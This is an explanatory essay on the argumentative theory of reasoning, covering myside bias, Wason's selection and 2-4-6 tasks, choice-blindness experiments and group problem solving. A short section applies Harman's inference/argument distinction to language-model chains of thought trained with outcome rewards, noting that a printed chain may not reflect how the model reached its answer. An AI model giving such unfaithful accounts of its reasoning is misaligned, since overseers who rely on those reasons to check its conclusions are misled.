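# The Argumentative Theory of Reasoning, and Whether Trained Chains of Thought Are Justifications

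## What the argumentative theory claims

The argumentative theory of reasoning is the hypothesis that human reasoning evolved mainly because it let people persuade others with arguments and judge the arguments others put to them. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber published its main statement in 2011 and extended it in a 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*. The more usual view, which goes back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, is that reasoning helps individuals know more and decide better. Sperber first proposed the theory as a "sketchy hypothesis", and Mercier worked it out in his doctoral research, as the two recalled in New Humanist's interview *why do we use reason to reach nonsensical conclusions* (2017).

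### The puzzle

Since the 1960s, people have often performed poorly in experiments on reasoning. For example, if every card with a vowel also has an even number, then a card with no even number has no vowel. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, cite a review in which 40% of participants, on average, failed to draw this kind of conclusion.

The errors also lean in one direction. When people reason about an opinion they already hold, they mostly come up with support for it, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Mercier and Sperber now prefer the name "myside bias", because people show it only in favour of their own views and are not inclined to confirm ideas they do not share, even when asked. Mercier (2011) argues in the talk *The Argumentative Theory* that such a bias would have no place if reasoning existed to give individuals better beliefs.

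Many psychologists explain the errors with dual-process theories, which divide the mind into two systems. System 1 consists of fast, unconscious processes that are broadly reliable but err in systematic ways. System 2, or reasoning, is slow and conscious, and its function is to correct System 1's errors. Mercier's 2025 entry on reasoning and argumentation in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* gives the standard illustration. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The first price that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

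On the dual-process account, reasoning should correct that mistake. Mercier and Sperber reply that reasoning also introduces new mistakes. They add that people who reason about an intuitive conclusion tend to rationalize it, finding reasons in its favour instead of correcting it. They do not deny that reasoning sometimes corrects an intuition or helps a person in an unfamiliar situation, but they doubt that these occasional gains could outweigh its disadvantages and explain its peculiar features.

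A second oddity, according to the 2017 book, is that only humans reason. Few species have echolocation because it helps mainly animals that live with very little light. But better beliefs and decisions would help almost any animal anywhere, as sight does, and sight evolved many times. On the usual view, reason is therefore what Mercier and Sperber call "a flawed superpower" (quoted in Stone's 2022 review, *The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber*).

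### Inference, reasoning and argument

The theory depends on a narrow sense of "reasoning". Mercier and Sperber start from inference, which they define as the production of new mental representations, such as beliefs, expectations or plans, from earlier ones. Inference need not be conscious, and both perception and the control of movement involve it. A pedestrian who sees a car coming fast stays on the kerb without considering reasons to do so. On this account, people may be aware of their conclusions, but they never observe the inferential process itself. Mercier and Sperber call a belief intuitive when the person who holds it is not aware of reasons for it.

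Reasoning is the special case in which a person attends to the reasons as well as to the conclusion. In Mercier's example, a shopper who compares prices and calorie counts before buying chocolate spread for the first time is reasoning, while one who takes the usual box of cereal off the shelf is not.

An argument is a representation, not a process. It contains premises and a conclusion, and spells out, at least in part, how the premises support the conclusion. Mercier and Sperber follow the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who warned that the steps of an inference, which are mental events that cause one another over time, are often confused with the steps of an argument, which are logically related. A person can reach a conclusion through steps that match no argument, or give a sound argument whose steps played no part in how anyone reached its conclusion.

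Mercier and Sperber claim that people recognize a good argument by intuition. Their example is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am." Most people believe that they exist without ever having looked for a reason. Those who do look will probably find Descartes's argument convincing, because it seems evident that thinking is a good enough reason to accept that one exists. It is not evident why, however, and philosophers still dispute the question. Readers have an intuition that the argument is good, but they have no access to the process that produces the intuition.

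Every argument must eventually rest on an intuitive judgment that a reason supports a conclusion. If each such judgment required a further reason, the demand for reasons would never end, as in Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the tortoise. Mercier and Sperber therefore reject the idea of a separate reasoning system that supervises intuition. They describe reasoning as one intuitive mechanism among many, similar to the one people use to grasp what others think, but specialised for reasons. The conscious part consists of linking steps that each seem strong enough, expressing them, and deciding whether to accept the conclusion. Because people can have reasons for beliefs about anything, this specialised mechanism yields conclusions in every domain and so looks like a general intelligence.

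### From communication to argument

Mercier and Sperber use "function" in its biological sense, meaning an effect of a trait that causally explains why the trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions, and biologists can sometimes identify the main one by asking what the trait suits best. Human feet serve for both walking and running, but their posture, with the whole sole on the ground, suits walking better, which is strong evidence that walking is their main function. Likewise, they claim that reasoning may well have brought several advantages, but that its features suit argument better than solitary thought.

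The evolutionary case for this begins with communication, which persists only if it benefits both senders and receivers. Senders who gained nothing would stop sending, and receivers who were regularly worse off for listening would stop listening. Dishonest senders threaten communication because they can gain at receivers' expense.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) describes how speakers and listeners expect different things from a conversation. The listener expects to learn something true and relevant, while the speaker expects to produce some effect on the listener, which a false statement may do as well as a true one. People have nothing to gain by misleading anyone when they teach their own children or coordinate a joint action, but they also talk with many others whose interests diverge from theirs. Some animals avoid this problem with signals that are themselves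 proof of what they convey. For example, a deer with heavy antlers shows that it is strong enough to carry them. Saying "I am not mute" aloud likewise proves it true, but this works for hardly any other sentence.

Listeners therefore need to protect themselves, and Sperber and his colleagues call the mental mechanisms they use to do so "epistemic vigilance". The two most important are adjusting trust in a speaker according to how competent and well-meaning the speaker seems, and checking what the speaker says against existing beliefs. Three-year-olds already show rudiments of the first where competence is concerned, and between three and six children learn in stages to distrust malevolent informants. Listeners can be vigilant without being generally suspicious. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people trust that they won't collide because they keep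 a loose watch on one another's paths, and watch more closely when somebody looks aggressive or absent-minded.

However, a vigilant listener may reject a true claim because it conflicts with her beliefs. This protects her from deceit, but she may lose valuable information and the chance to correct a mistake of her own. If she trusts the speaker a great deal, she may revise her beliefs on his word alone. If she does not, both of them lose. Mercier asks his audience to imagine two ancestors who cannot reason. When they disagree, neither can persuade the other, and they miss the chance to cooperate.

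A speaker can use an argument to convince a listener who would not take his word for the conclusion. He picks premises that she already believes, or is willing to take on trust, and shows that, once she accepts them, rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. She can then examine the argument on its merits. The New Humanist interview gives the example of a passenger who wants the driver to take a longer route, when the driver trusts his own sense of direction over the passenger's. Insisting will achieve nothing, but if the passenger can explain that there is roadwork along the usual route, the driver can assess that reason for himself.

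The theory requires that both parties gain from such an exchange. Many readers of the 2011 article took it to mean that reasoning is a device for manipulating people, but Sperber (2017), in *The Function of Reason*, rejects this reading on evolutionary grounds. If speakers evolved a way to harm listeners, listeners would probably evolve countermeasures, and if arguments did not benefit listeners, they would stop paying attention. Skill in producing arguments could persist only alongside skill in evaluating them.

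The evolutionary account is a reconstruction of the distant past. Mercier and Sperber concede that there can hardly be archaeological evidence of argument in early human groups, though anthropologists have repeatedly watched people argue in small traditional societies. Dogramaci's *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020) questions the assumption that speakers benefit from persuading others of whatever the speakers already believe. The evolutionary account cannot settle such doubts by itself, and Mercier and Sperber rest their case on what experimenters can observe in people today.

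### What the theory predicts

Mercier argues that a claim about function can be tested like a claim about a tool. Someone who thinks hammers are for driving screws can try it and will soon drop the idea. Mercier and Sperber derive a set of features that reasoning should have if it serves argument. They say they would count the hypothesis as false if reasoning lacked those features, and all the more so if its main features fitted some other function.

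If the theory is right, people should produce and evaluate arguments competently, and do it best in a real exchange with somebody who disagrees. Mercier and Sperber admit that other accounts are compatible with this competence, but their theory would fail without it. The predicted differences between settings are more informative. People who fail an abstract logic problem should be able to handle the same logical form when someone uses it to try to convince them of something, and groups that debate a problem should outperform their members working alone.

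The theory also predicts that people will have a myside bias when they produce reasons, because someone who wants to convince an opponent should look for arguments for her own side and not for his. It predicts that people will judge the reasons of others without that bias, because a listener who dismissed every unwelcome argument would miss useful information. People should, on this view, accept strong arguments even when these challenge their beliefs and come from a source they do not fully trust. Mercier and Sperber regard this asymmetry as an important and original part of the theory. It also distinguishes the theory from its rivals more than the other predictions do. A psychologist who thinks of reasoning as an aid to the individual can treat the myside bias as a defect, but will find it harder to explain why the defect should go away when the same person evaluates somebody else's argument.

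Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, expect people to be lazy about the quality of their own reasons and demanding about the quality of other people's. Laziness is sensible for a speaker in conversation, because strong arguments are hard to find and she can open with a banal one, then learn from the response what she needs to improve. The same habit looks like shallow thinking in an experiment where nobody responds.

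An example from the 2017 book, which Dogramaci quotes, is meant to show that two biased reasoners can save each other work. The engineers Ella and Dick must choose a design for a bridge they will build together. Ella favours a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever. Each could research the case for and against both designs. If instead each builds the case only for the design he or she prefers, and they then debate, each has half as many arguments to find. This saves work only if evaluating an argument is easier than finding one and both engineers want a good bridge. Dogramaci doubts that the saving is large enough to explain why a bias evolved, since the considerations behind most everyday choices are not that hard to think of.

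Not every failure to look for contrary evidence counts as bias in this sense. A man who remembers putting his keys in his trousers does not consider that they might be in his jacket by now. According to the theory, he is not reasoning badly, because he holds an intuitive belief that nobody has challenged and is not reasoning at all.

The theory also covers solitary reasoning, which Mercier and Sperber predict is mostly proactive, meaning that people rehearse for a challenge they expect. People typically do this when they know that others nearby strongly disagree. Someone who hears an opposing political opinion on television, for example, finds it hard not to think of replies. The theory predicts that she will mostly think of support for the opinion she already holds. Because she rarely meets the people she is rehearsing against, she does not learn how they would have answered, and she may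 well end up more confident than before. Psychologists call reasoning toward a conclusion the reasoner already wants "motivated reasoning".

The last prediction is that when people reflect on a decision without a strong intuition about what to do, they will be drawn towards the option that is easiest to defend, whether or not it is the best one. Researchers on decision making call this pattern reason-based choice.

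### Justification, and reasons after the fact

In the 2011 article, the function of reasoning is to argue. *The Enigma of Reason* adds a second social function, justifying oneself. Humans cooperate far more than other primates do, including with non-kin, so they need to know who makes a reliable partner. They see only a little of what others do, and what they see can be interpreted in several ways, so they also rely on testimony and gossip, which build reputations. This gives people an incentive to explain their own conduct in a good light and to assess other people's explanations. For example, a driver who takes the long way round and cannot say why will strike his passenger as having no sense of direction.

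Justifying differs from arguing in what the speaker wants from the audience. Sperber explains that people who justify themselves want to show that they had good reasons and can be trusted to have similarly good ones in future, not to get others to think or act as they did. Because they added justification to the theory, Mercier and Sperber now call their approach "interactionist", though the older name is still in use and Mercier's web page uses both. Dogramaci complains that the book leaves it unclear what evolutionary benefit justifying is supposed to bring.

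Mercier and Sperber also make a stronger claim, that reasons serve chiefly to "explain and justify after the fact the conclusions we have reached" (quoted in Dogramaci) rather than to lead us to them. Elsewhere in their book they call the causal role that people assign to reasons "largely fictitious". They argue that people choose which reasons to attribute to themselves and others less for psychological accuracy than for their value as justifications. On this view, people ordinarily engage in post-hoc rationalization, finding reasons for a conclusion that those reasons did not cause.

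Dogramaci clarifies this claim with two terms from philosophy. A motivating reason causes the belief or action it is a reason for, while a normative reason actually counts in favour of that belief or action, whether or not it caused anything. The reasons Mercier and Sperber have in mind need not be either kind. Dogramaci proposes calling them "advertised" normative reasons, meaning considerations that people present to themselves and others as good reasons.

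Reasons can have considerable effects once a speaker states them, even if it is doubtful that they helped produce her own conclusion. Others learn from them what to expect of her, she commits herself to a standard, and a listener who finds the reasons strong may change his mind because of them. Mercier and Sperber's theory requires that reasons can persuade listeners in this way.

### Chains of thought and rewards

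It is also an open question whether the reasons a large language model states contribute to its conclusions. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, generate text piece by piece. Many now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers first obtained these chains by prompting. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), giving models a few worked examples, each with an input, a chain of thought and an output, led them to explain themselves step by step and raised their scores in mathematics and logic. Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, specifically to produce such chains.

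The training uses reinforcement learning, a method that makes behaviour more likely when a reward follows it. In the notation of *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026), a model with adjustable parameters θ receives a prompt *x*, writes a chain of steps *s*, and gives a final answer *y*. Training adjusts θ so as to raise the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[R(x, s, y)],

where the average runs over the chains that the model tends to write for that prompt. The letter *s* appears in the formula, but in the commonest methods it makes no direct difference to the score. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Under the scheme described in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), the model earns a reward of 1 if a program can extract a correct solution from its response, and the text of its thinking is not part of what the checking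 program receives. The alternative is a process reward, for which a second model scores each step, and this requires costly annotation.

One score at the end thus has to train every token (a word or piece of a word) in a long text. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns students that a chain of thought is "an interface, not a guarantee of reasoning". Harman's distinction between the steps of an inference and the steps of an argument applies directly to the computation that produces a model's answer and the chain printed above the answer. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how far the chain reflects that computation. An outcome reward does not measure faithfulness, because two chains that end in the same correct answer earn the same score even if only one describes how the model got there.

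## Finding arguments for one's own side and judging them leniently

The distinction between an argument and the inference behind it also matters in experiments on people. Typically a participant reaches an answer quickly and then explains it, and psychologists want to know whether explaining the answer affected it. The argumentative theory predicts that it usually has little effect, because people look mainly for reasons on their own side (the myside bias) and because they judge their own reasons leniently. These failings are separate, since someone who searched on only one side but had high standards would notice when none of the reasons she found was good enough.

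Early studies of informal argument found that people argue mainly for their own side and accept weak arguments for it. The psychologists David Perkins and Deanna Kuhn asked people questions such as what causes children to fail at school, gave them a few minutes to think, and had them defend a view. As Mercier and Sperber summarize the results, participants gave plausible causal stories in place of evidence, made superficial arguments, and seldom anticipated objections. Mercier and Sperber doubt that participants were incapable of arguing better. Participants who had evidence available preferred to use it, and people who had debated a topic argued better about it afterwards. In one study, mock jurors reached a verdict and then heard an alternative, and nearly all of them could argue against it. So people can find counterarguments, but they do so far more readily against someone else's claim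 than against their own.

Questions about schools have no agreed answer, so it is hard to say how bad an argument is. Logical problems do not have this drawback.

### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the best-known of these problems, the selection task, in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the participant can see E, K, 4 and 7. The experimenter states the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The participant must pick exactly the cards she needs to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

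The correct answer is E and 7, because an odd number on the back of the E or a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule. The K does not matter because the rule makes no claim about consonants, and the 4 does not matter because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant on its back. Mercier and Sperber put the usual success rate at around 10%, while *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) puts it at around 20%. The two most common mistakes are including the 4 and leaving out the 7.

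Wason blamed confirmation bias for participants choosing the 4, which can only agree with the rule, over the 7, which can refute it. Jonathan Evans, another psychologist, cast doubt on this by adding a negation, so that a card with a vowel must *not* have an even number on its back. Participants still chose E and 4, which is the right answer under the new rule because a vowel paired with an even number would break it. In both versions, participants chose the cards mentioned in the rule, whether or not those cards could refute it. Mercier and Sperber attribute this first choice to the intuitive mechanisms that people use to understand speech, which direct attention to whatever a speaker has made relevant. This habit is sensible in conversation and doesn't favour confirmation.

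Mercier and Sperber place the bias at the next step. Once participants have noticed E and 4, they use reasoning to justify picking those cards instead of asking what might be on the back of the 7. The reasons they give for their choice therefore did not produce it.

Most attempts to make the task easier help little or not at all. Offering money motivates participants, but they still fail. Telling them to look for violations of the rule helps modestly, as does familiar content. Rules about permissions, obligations or catching cheaters help more reliably, though psychologists disagree about why. People do far better when they discuss the problem in groups. People with higher general intelligence do somewhat better (the correlation is .33), but even well-educated people with experience of reasoning problems find the abstract version hard.

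### Guessing a rule from examples

In Wason's other famous problem, from 1960, the experimenter has a rule in mind for sets of three numbers and says that 2, 4, 6 fits it. The participant proposes sets of her own, hears whether each one fits, and announces the rule when she feels ready. If she guesses "even numbers in ascending order", she will probably propose 8, 10, 12 and then perhaps 20, 22, 24. She will hear that both fit, because the rule is only that the numbers ascend.

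Klayman and Ha (1987) used the term "positive test strategy" for testing a guess by checking cases that should fit if it is right. Whether this works depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. Let H be the triples that fit the participant's guess and T the triples that fit the true rule. A positive test is a triple from H, so it can refute the guess only if it lies outside T. In Wason's problem, the participant guesses "ascending even numbers" when the true rule is "ascending numbers". H therefore lies entirely inside T, and every positive test gets a "yes". To discover her mistake, she would need to propose a triple that she expects to fail, such as 3, 5, 11. If the guess and the true rule were swapped, 3, 5, 11 would be a positive test and would refute her guess.

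Mercier and Sperber follow Klayman and Ha in holding that the positive test strategy is effective in most situations, and that Wason designed a case where it fails. They compare the strategy to looking for keys where one remembers putting them, and treat participants' early tests as a sound heuristic that involves no reasoning in Mercier and Sperber's sense.

They find it more striking that fewer than one in ten participants manage to falsify their own hypotheses even when experimenters tell them to try. When the hypothesis comes from someone else, more participants seem to try to falsify it, and they give it up much more readily for another. This contrast is the evidence that supports the theory. Failure on the 2-4-6 task alone doesn't support it, because if participants are not reasoning when they choose their triples, their choices are not evidence that reasoning is biased.

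### Conclusions that people want to reject

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises about categories. For example, "no cats are birds" and "all birds are animals" together imply that some animals are not cats. This conclusion is obviously true, so it is easy to accept without checking that it follows from the premises. When letters replace the categories (no C are B, all B are A, therefore some A are not C), fewer than 10% of people solve the syllogism.

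According to the mental model theory, people picture a situation in which the premises are true and draw a conclusion from it. They should then look for another situation in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false. Studies that Mercier and Sperber review found that people seldom do this and base their answer on the first situation they picture. As with the cards, participants seldom test their first intuition.

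People do test an argument when they dislike its conclusion. If a syllogism seems to lead to "all fish are trout", participants try to show that the premises support the opposite. Looking for a counterexample is the correct procedure, so they are better at telling valid syllogisms from invalid ones when the conclusion is unbelievable, as Evans and his colleagues showed in 1983. They don't spend any longer on these syllogisms. They are also more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. In daily life, people who trust conclusions that fit what they already know are usually right, but the habit leads to errors when they are asked to judge the logic alone.

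### Motive and working memory

If wanting to reject a claim can make people look for counterexamples, it should also help them with the four-card task. An earlier experiment by George (1991) seemed to show this. Participants imagined buying a car, and 64% chose the card that could refute the rule when it predicted that the buyer would be dissatisfied, compared with 27% when it predicted satisfaction. However, the refuting card in the first case was labelled "satisfied buyer", and people often chose that card whichever rule they were testing, so they may have chosen it just because it appealed to them.

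Dawson and colleagues removed this problem by giving everyone the same four cards and varying who had a reason to dislike the rule. In their first study, 44 Cornell undergraduates answered 24 questions about the strength of their emotions, worded so that nearly everyone scored clearly high or clearly low. The experimenter then described research on monks and rabbis. He or she told about half of the participants that the scientists suspected everyone with *low* emotional lability (changeability) died early, and told the rest the same about *high* lability. The cards read "Low Emotional Lability", "High Emotional Lability", "Early Death" and "Late Death". Participants had to pick the two that would test the rule.

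The rule linked some participants' own scores to an early death, and 46% of them chose correctly, compared with 10% of the others. Most people in both groups found the card that named the rule's category, so the difference came from the "Late Death" card, which people usually overlook. Participants who hoped the rule was false had a reason to check that card, because it might show someone of their own temperament who had lived to old age. The researchers describe people as asking "Can I believe this?" of a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" of one they don't.

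The sample was small, with only 13 correct answers, 11 of them from threatened participants. The instruction to choose exactly two cards also made the problem easier, since random guessing would succeed one time in six, or about 17%. The unthreatened group scored below even that. In the second study, the rule said that every member of some group had a certain trait, which could be flattering or unflattering. According to Mercier and Sperber, people who belonged to the group and saw the unflattering version got more than 50% right, compared with under 20% in every other condition. Neither an unflattering rule nor a rule about one's own group was therefore enough by itself.

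A later experiment produced a less clear pattern. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* (2015) used a variant of the task with rules of the kind political commentators like, such as "the incumbent always wins when unemployment falls." Americans judged these rules just before or just after the 2012 presidential election. The researchers found an interaction among three factors, including the participant's ideology and the winner the rule predicted, so a simple wish to reject the rule does not explain the results.

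The usual rival explanation of one-sided search, which the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird has defended, is that working memory is limited. Looking for a counterexample requires people to hold a second possibility in mind alongside the first, which exceeds their capacity. Mercier and Sperber reply that people are very good at refuting claims they disagree with, even though those tasks are no easier. Dawson's experiments support this reply, because the threatened and unthreatened participants saw the same cards and needed the same amount of memory. Greater effort doesn't seem to explain the results either, since paying people makes them try harder without improving their performance.

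The reply does not fully explain away the limits. Over half of the participants in the first study who had every reason to refute the rule still failed to do so, although they had only two cards to find. The correlation between success and intelligence also suggests that some people lack the ability, not just the motivation. The evidence supports a weaker claim than Mercier and Sperber's: many people who fail the task have the ability to solve it but do not use it, while others probably could not solve it even if they wanted to.

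### Passing off people's own arguments as someone else's

These experiments test how people search for reasons. They show less about whether people judge their own arguments leniently, because a person who gives a poor argument may have failed to find a better one, and a person who rejects someone else's argument may do so because it is worse than her own. To test for leniency, the same person would have to judge the same argument twice, once presented as her own and once as a stranger's.

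Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, did this with a method called choice blindness. Experimenters record a participant's choice, secretly alter it, and then treat the altered choice as the one she made. In a 2012 study by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, people rated their agreement with moral statements, such as "It is wrong to do something that might harm the innocent." The experimenters then used sleight of hand to reverse some of the statements on the form. More than half of the participants often missed the switch and argued coherently and in detail for the opposite of what they had originally said. Researchers have also found choice blindness in judgments of facial attractiveness, the taste of jam, the smell of tea and voices, and in financial decisions.

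The 2016 team, which included Mercier, gave 237 Americans five syllogisms, each with one premise left unstated. Participants chose one of five conclusions for each and wrote down why. They then saw each problem again, with their earlier answer beside an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. On four of the problems, participants saw their real earlier answer, though the researchers had written the other person's argument. On the remaining problem, the researchers swapped the two answers. Participants who had chosen a wrong conclusion were told they had chosen the right one, and saw their wrong answer and their own explanation of it attributed to the other person. Those who had been right were told they had chosen the most common wrong answer, and saw their correct answer attributed to the other person. Participants could reject the argument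 by keeping the answer they were told was theirs.

At the end the researchers described the trick and asked whether participants had noticed it. They based the main analysis on those who said they had not. The second experiment followed the same plan with 174 new participants, but asked them for a fast, intuitive answer before they wrote any argument.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
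| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Participants in the main analysis | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been invalid | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been valid | 41% | 43% |
| Valid answers before and after the swap | 41%, then 62% | 43%, then 64% |

More than half of the participants in the main analysis rejected an argument they had made themselves a few minutes earlier. They rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, by about 25 percentage points in each experiment. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in fifty.

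The added stage in the second experiment shows that writing arguments did little to help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. On the problem that the researchers later altered, 141 participants kept their fast answer after explaining it and 23 changed it. They were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%). In the group that never noticed the swap, the share with the right answer fell from 53% to 43% after they gave reasons. Participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they judged the same arguments as a stranger's. Trouche and colleagues conclude that laziness in reasoning is selective, and explain it as Mercier and Sperber do.

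Participants often misjudged their own arguments. About two in five of those who had been right rejected their own sound argument and ended up with a wrong answer. Around a third of those who had been wrong were convinced again by their own bad argument and gave up a right answer.

Besides changing who the argument was attributed to, the second stage showed participants two answers side by side, one of which was usually right. Participants saw no alternative answer in the first stage, so some of the improvement may have come from recognizing the right answer. A control group that saw the same pair of answers with the true labels would show how much.

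A further complication comes from Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, in which the same four researchers used the swap on plain numbers. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries and then saw an estimate from an "advisor", which on one or two questions was really their own, while a different number appeared under their name. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice,

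weight of advice = |*f* − *i*| / |*a* − *i*|,

where *i* is the initial estimate, *a* the advice and *f* the final estimate. Somebody who starts at 60, hears 80 and settles on 65 gives the advice a weight of 0.25. Giving both numbers equal weight would produce 0.5.

| Experiment | Participants | Weight of genuine advice | Weight of own estimate, labelled as advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
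| 2 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4 (quick answers) | 50 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

In all four experiments, people who had missed the swap leaned towards the number labelled as theirs and away from the one they had actually given. No arguments were involved. The bias was no weaker when the researchers told people to answer as fast as they could, and people who took longer were not more biased, so it probably does not come from thinking up reasons. The researchers see it as a default form of epistemic vigilance.

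This weakens one half of the 2016 result. If people keep any answer labeled as their own, some of those who "rejected" their own argument did not evaluate it at all. The label was the same for good and bad arguments, so it would have led people to reject both equally often. It therefore cannot explain the other half of the result, the 25-point gap between the two rejection rates. That gap is the better evidence that people judge arguments more carefully when they think someone else made them.

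### The participants who noticed

Roughly half of the participants in 2016 said they had noticed the swap, compared with 16% to 32% in the experiments with numbers. The researchers had to exclude them, because people who recognize their own argument cannot judge it as a stranger's. This exclusion was not random, since participants who had solved the altered problem were more likely to detect the swap than those who had not, by 64% to 41% in the first experiment and 61% to 30% in the second. The magazine Discover, in a report also called *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, concluded that some of the remaining participants were just not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

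The researchers accepted anyone's claim to have noticed the change, even though only 32% of the people who claimed this in the first experiment, and 40% in the second, could say which problem had changed. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that the remaining participants were fooled, but the rule probably also excluded some people who were fooled and said yes only after hearing the trick described. The researchers also checked whether people who had noticed were keeping quiet for fear of losing their fee. They promised half the participants in the second experiment that they would be paid whatever they answered, and it made no difference.

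Losing the participants who recognized their own argument probably inflates the reported share of rejections. People who remember an argument well enough to recognize it are likely to have thought it through and to still believe it, so they were also the most likely to stand by it. If all of them had accepted it, which is the most pessimistic assumption, the share of rejections would fall to about 26% in the first experiment and 30% in the second. That 30% is still about twice the 14% who changed their answer while writing their argument. Inattention does not explain the gap between good and bad arguments, because it would make people's choices more random and so shrink the gap.

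The two experiments agree closely, but the same team ran both, using the same syllogisms and recruiting Americans through the same website. An independent laboratory's experiment with everyday arguments would add more evidence than another experiment of this kind.

### Judging other people's arguments

Some experiments support the theory's other prediction, that the myside bias should not affect how people judge the arguments of others. In a 1979 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students heard either strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final exam. Those whom the exam would affect were much more influenced by the strong arguments than by the weak ones. Mercier and Sperber (2019) also cite an experiment in which Trouche, Shao and Mercier gave people equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted. The source did not seem to affect how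 people evaluated the arguments. Mercier and Sperber compare this with a mathematical proof, which convinces a competent reader equally whether an honest person or a scoundrel wrote it.

Both results concern people who had said little about their own opinions. Studies that measure opinions first give a less favourable picture. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, participants said how far they agreed with eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated an argument for each. Some arguments summarized the case on an educational website that covers both sides, while others were poor, contradicted themselves or appealed to authority. Participants rated the good arguments highest, but they also preferred arguments for what they already believed, and the largest effect of belief was bigger than the largest effect of quality.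 FORRT, a group that promotes open research, lists one successful replication in its atlas of replications, though the replication's first author, Deans-Browne, works regularly on the same question. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) similarly found that 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration as stronger when the arguments suited their attitude. People also rate research findings more favourably when the findings suit their views.

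Mercier and Sperber respond to results like these by saying that a participant who already holds an opinion is mostly producing her own arguments for or against the argument she is rating, rather than evaluating it. On their account, her bias is the same one people show whenever they produce arguments. That may well be what happens, but if every biased judgment counts as production, no experiment could show that evaluation is biased. To keep the claim testable, researchers would have to identify evaluation by something other than its fairness, such as the time people take or the counterarguments they list.

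Trouche and colleagues avoid the difficulty by describing the asymmetry differently. They say people are lenient towards any argument whose conclusion they accept, whoever made it, and demanding towards arguments whose conclusion they reject. People judge their own arguments leniently because they always agree with the conclusions. On this version, a supporter of abortion rights would be expected to rate a poor argument for her side too generously, so the British results don't count against the theory. But the theory can then no longer include the claim that listeners are unbiased, only that opponents examine an argument closely and accept it if it is strong.

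This version predicts that people will tell good arguments from bad ones better when they disagree with the conclusion. The older work on syllogisms found this, but political arguments may be different. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, used signal detection analysis, which measures a person's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones separately from their readiness to call any argument good. They found that this ability increased with the strength of participants' beliefs about the arguments, which they describe as unexpected. Another analysis of the same ratings did not find this increase, and they suspect that the two methods make different assumptions about how belief and ratings are related.

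## Why groups that argue solve problems individuals fail

The people who rated arguments in those studies could not discuss them with anyone. The argumentative theory predicts that people reason better when they can. If people look mainly for reasons on their own side but examine opposing reasons closely, two people who disagree can divide the work, as the engineers Ella and Dick did with their bridge designs. This division of cognitive labour implies that myside bias, which harms a solitary reasoner, does little damage in a group with mixed opinions and may even save effort. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), a paper about debate between language models, claims that a group of biased advocates who judge one another strictly will explore a problem more thoroughly than one neutral person could.

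### Alone, together, and alone again

Most tests of this idea use intellective tasks, which are problems whose answers people can prove using shared logic or mathematics. In the standard design, as Mercier and Sperber describe it, participants try the problem alone, discuss it in groups of four or five, and then work alone again. A control group works alone throughout, which shows how much people improve just by trying the problem again. The final solo stage shows whether members understood the group's answer or only went along with it.

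Once one member understands the problem, the group usually adopts her answer, even if she is the only one defending it. Psychologists call this "truth wins".

In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, only 9% of students working alone solved Wason's four-card selection task, but 75% of groups of five or six did. Mercier and Sperber round these figures to 10% and 80%.

Some of this gap would appear even if groups never discovered anything and only spread what one member already knew. Suppose that 10% of people can solve the task, and that chance decides who joins which group. The probability that a group of five contains no solver is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the probability that it contains at least one is

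1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

If every group with at least one solver succeeded and every other group failed, 41% of groups would succeed. Discussion must account for the successes above that rate. It must also account for most of the 41%, since a lone solver has to convince four other people. If the groups had voted without discussion, solvers would have been a majority in less than 1% of them.

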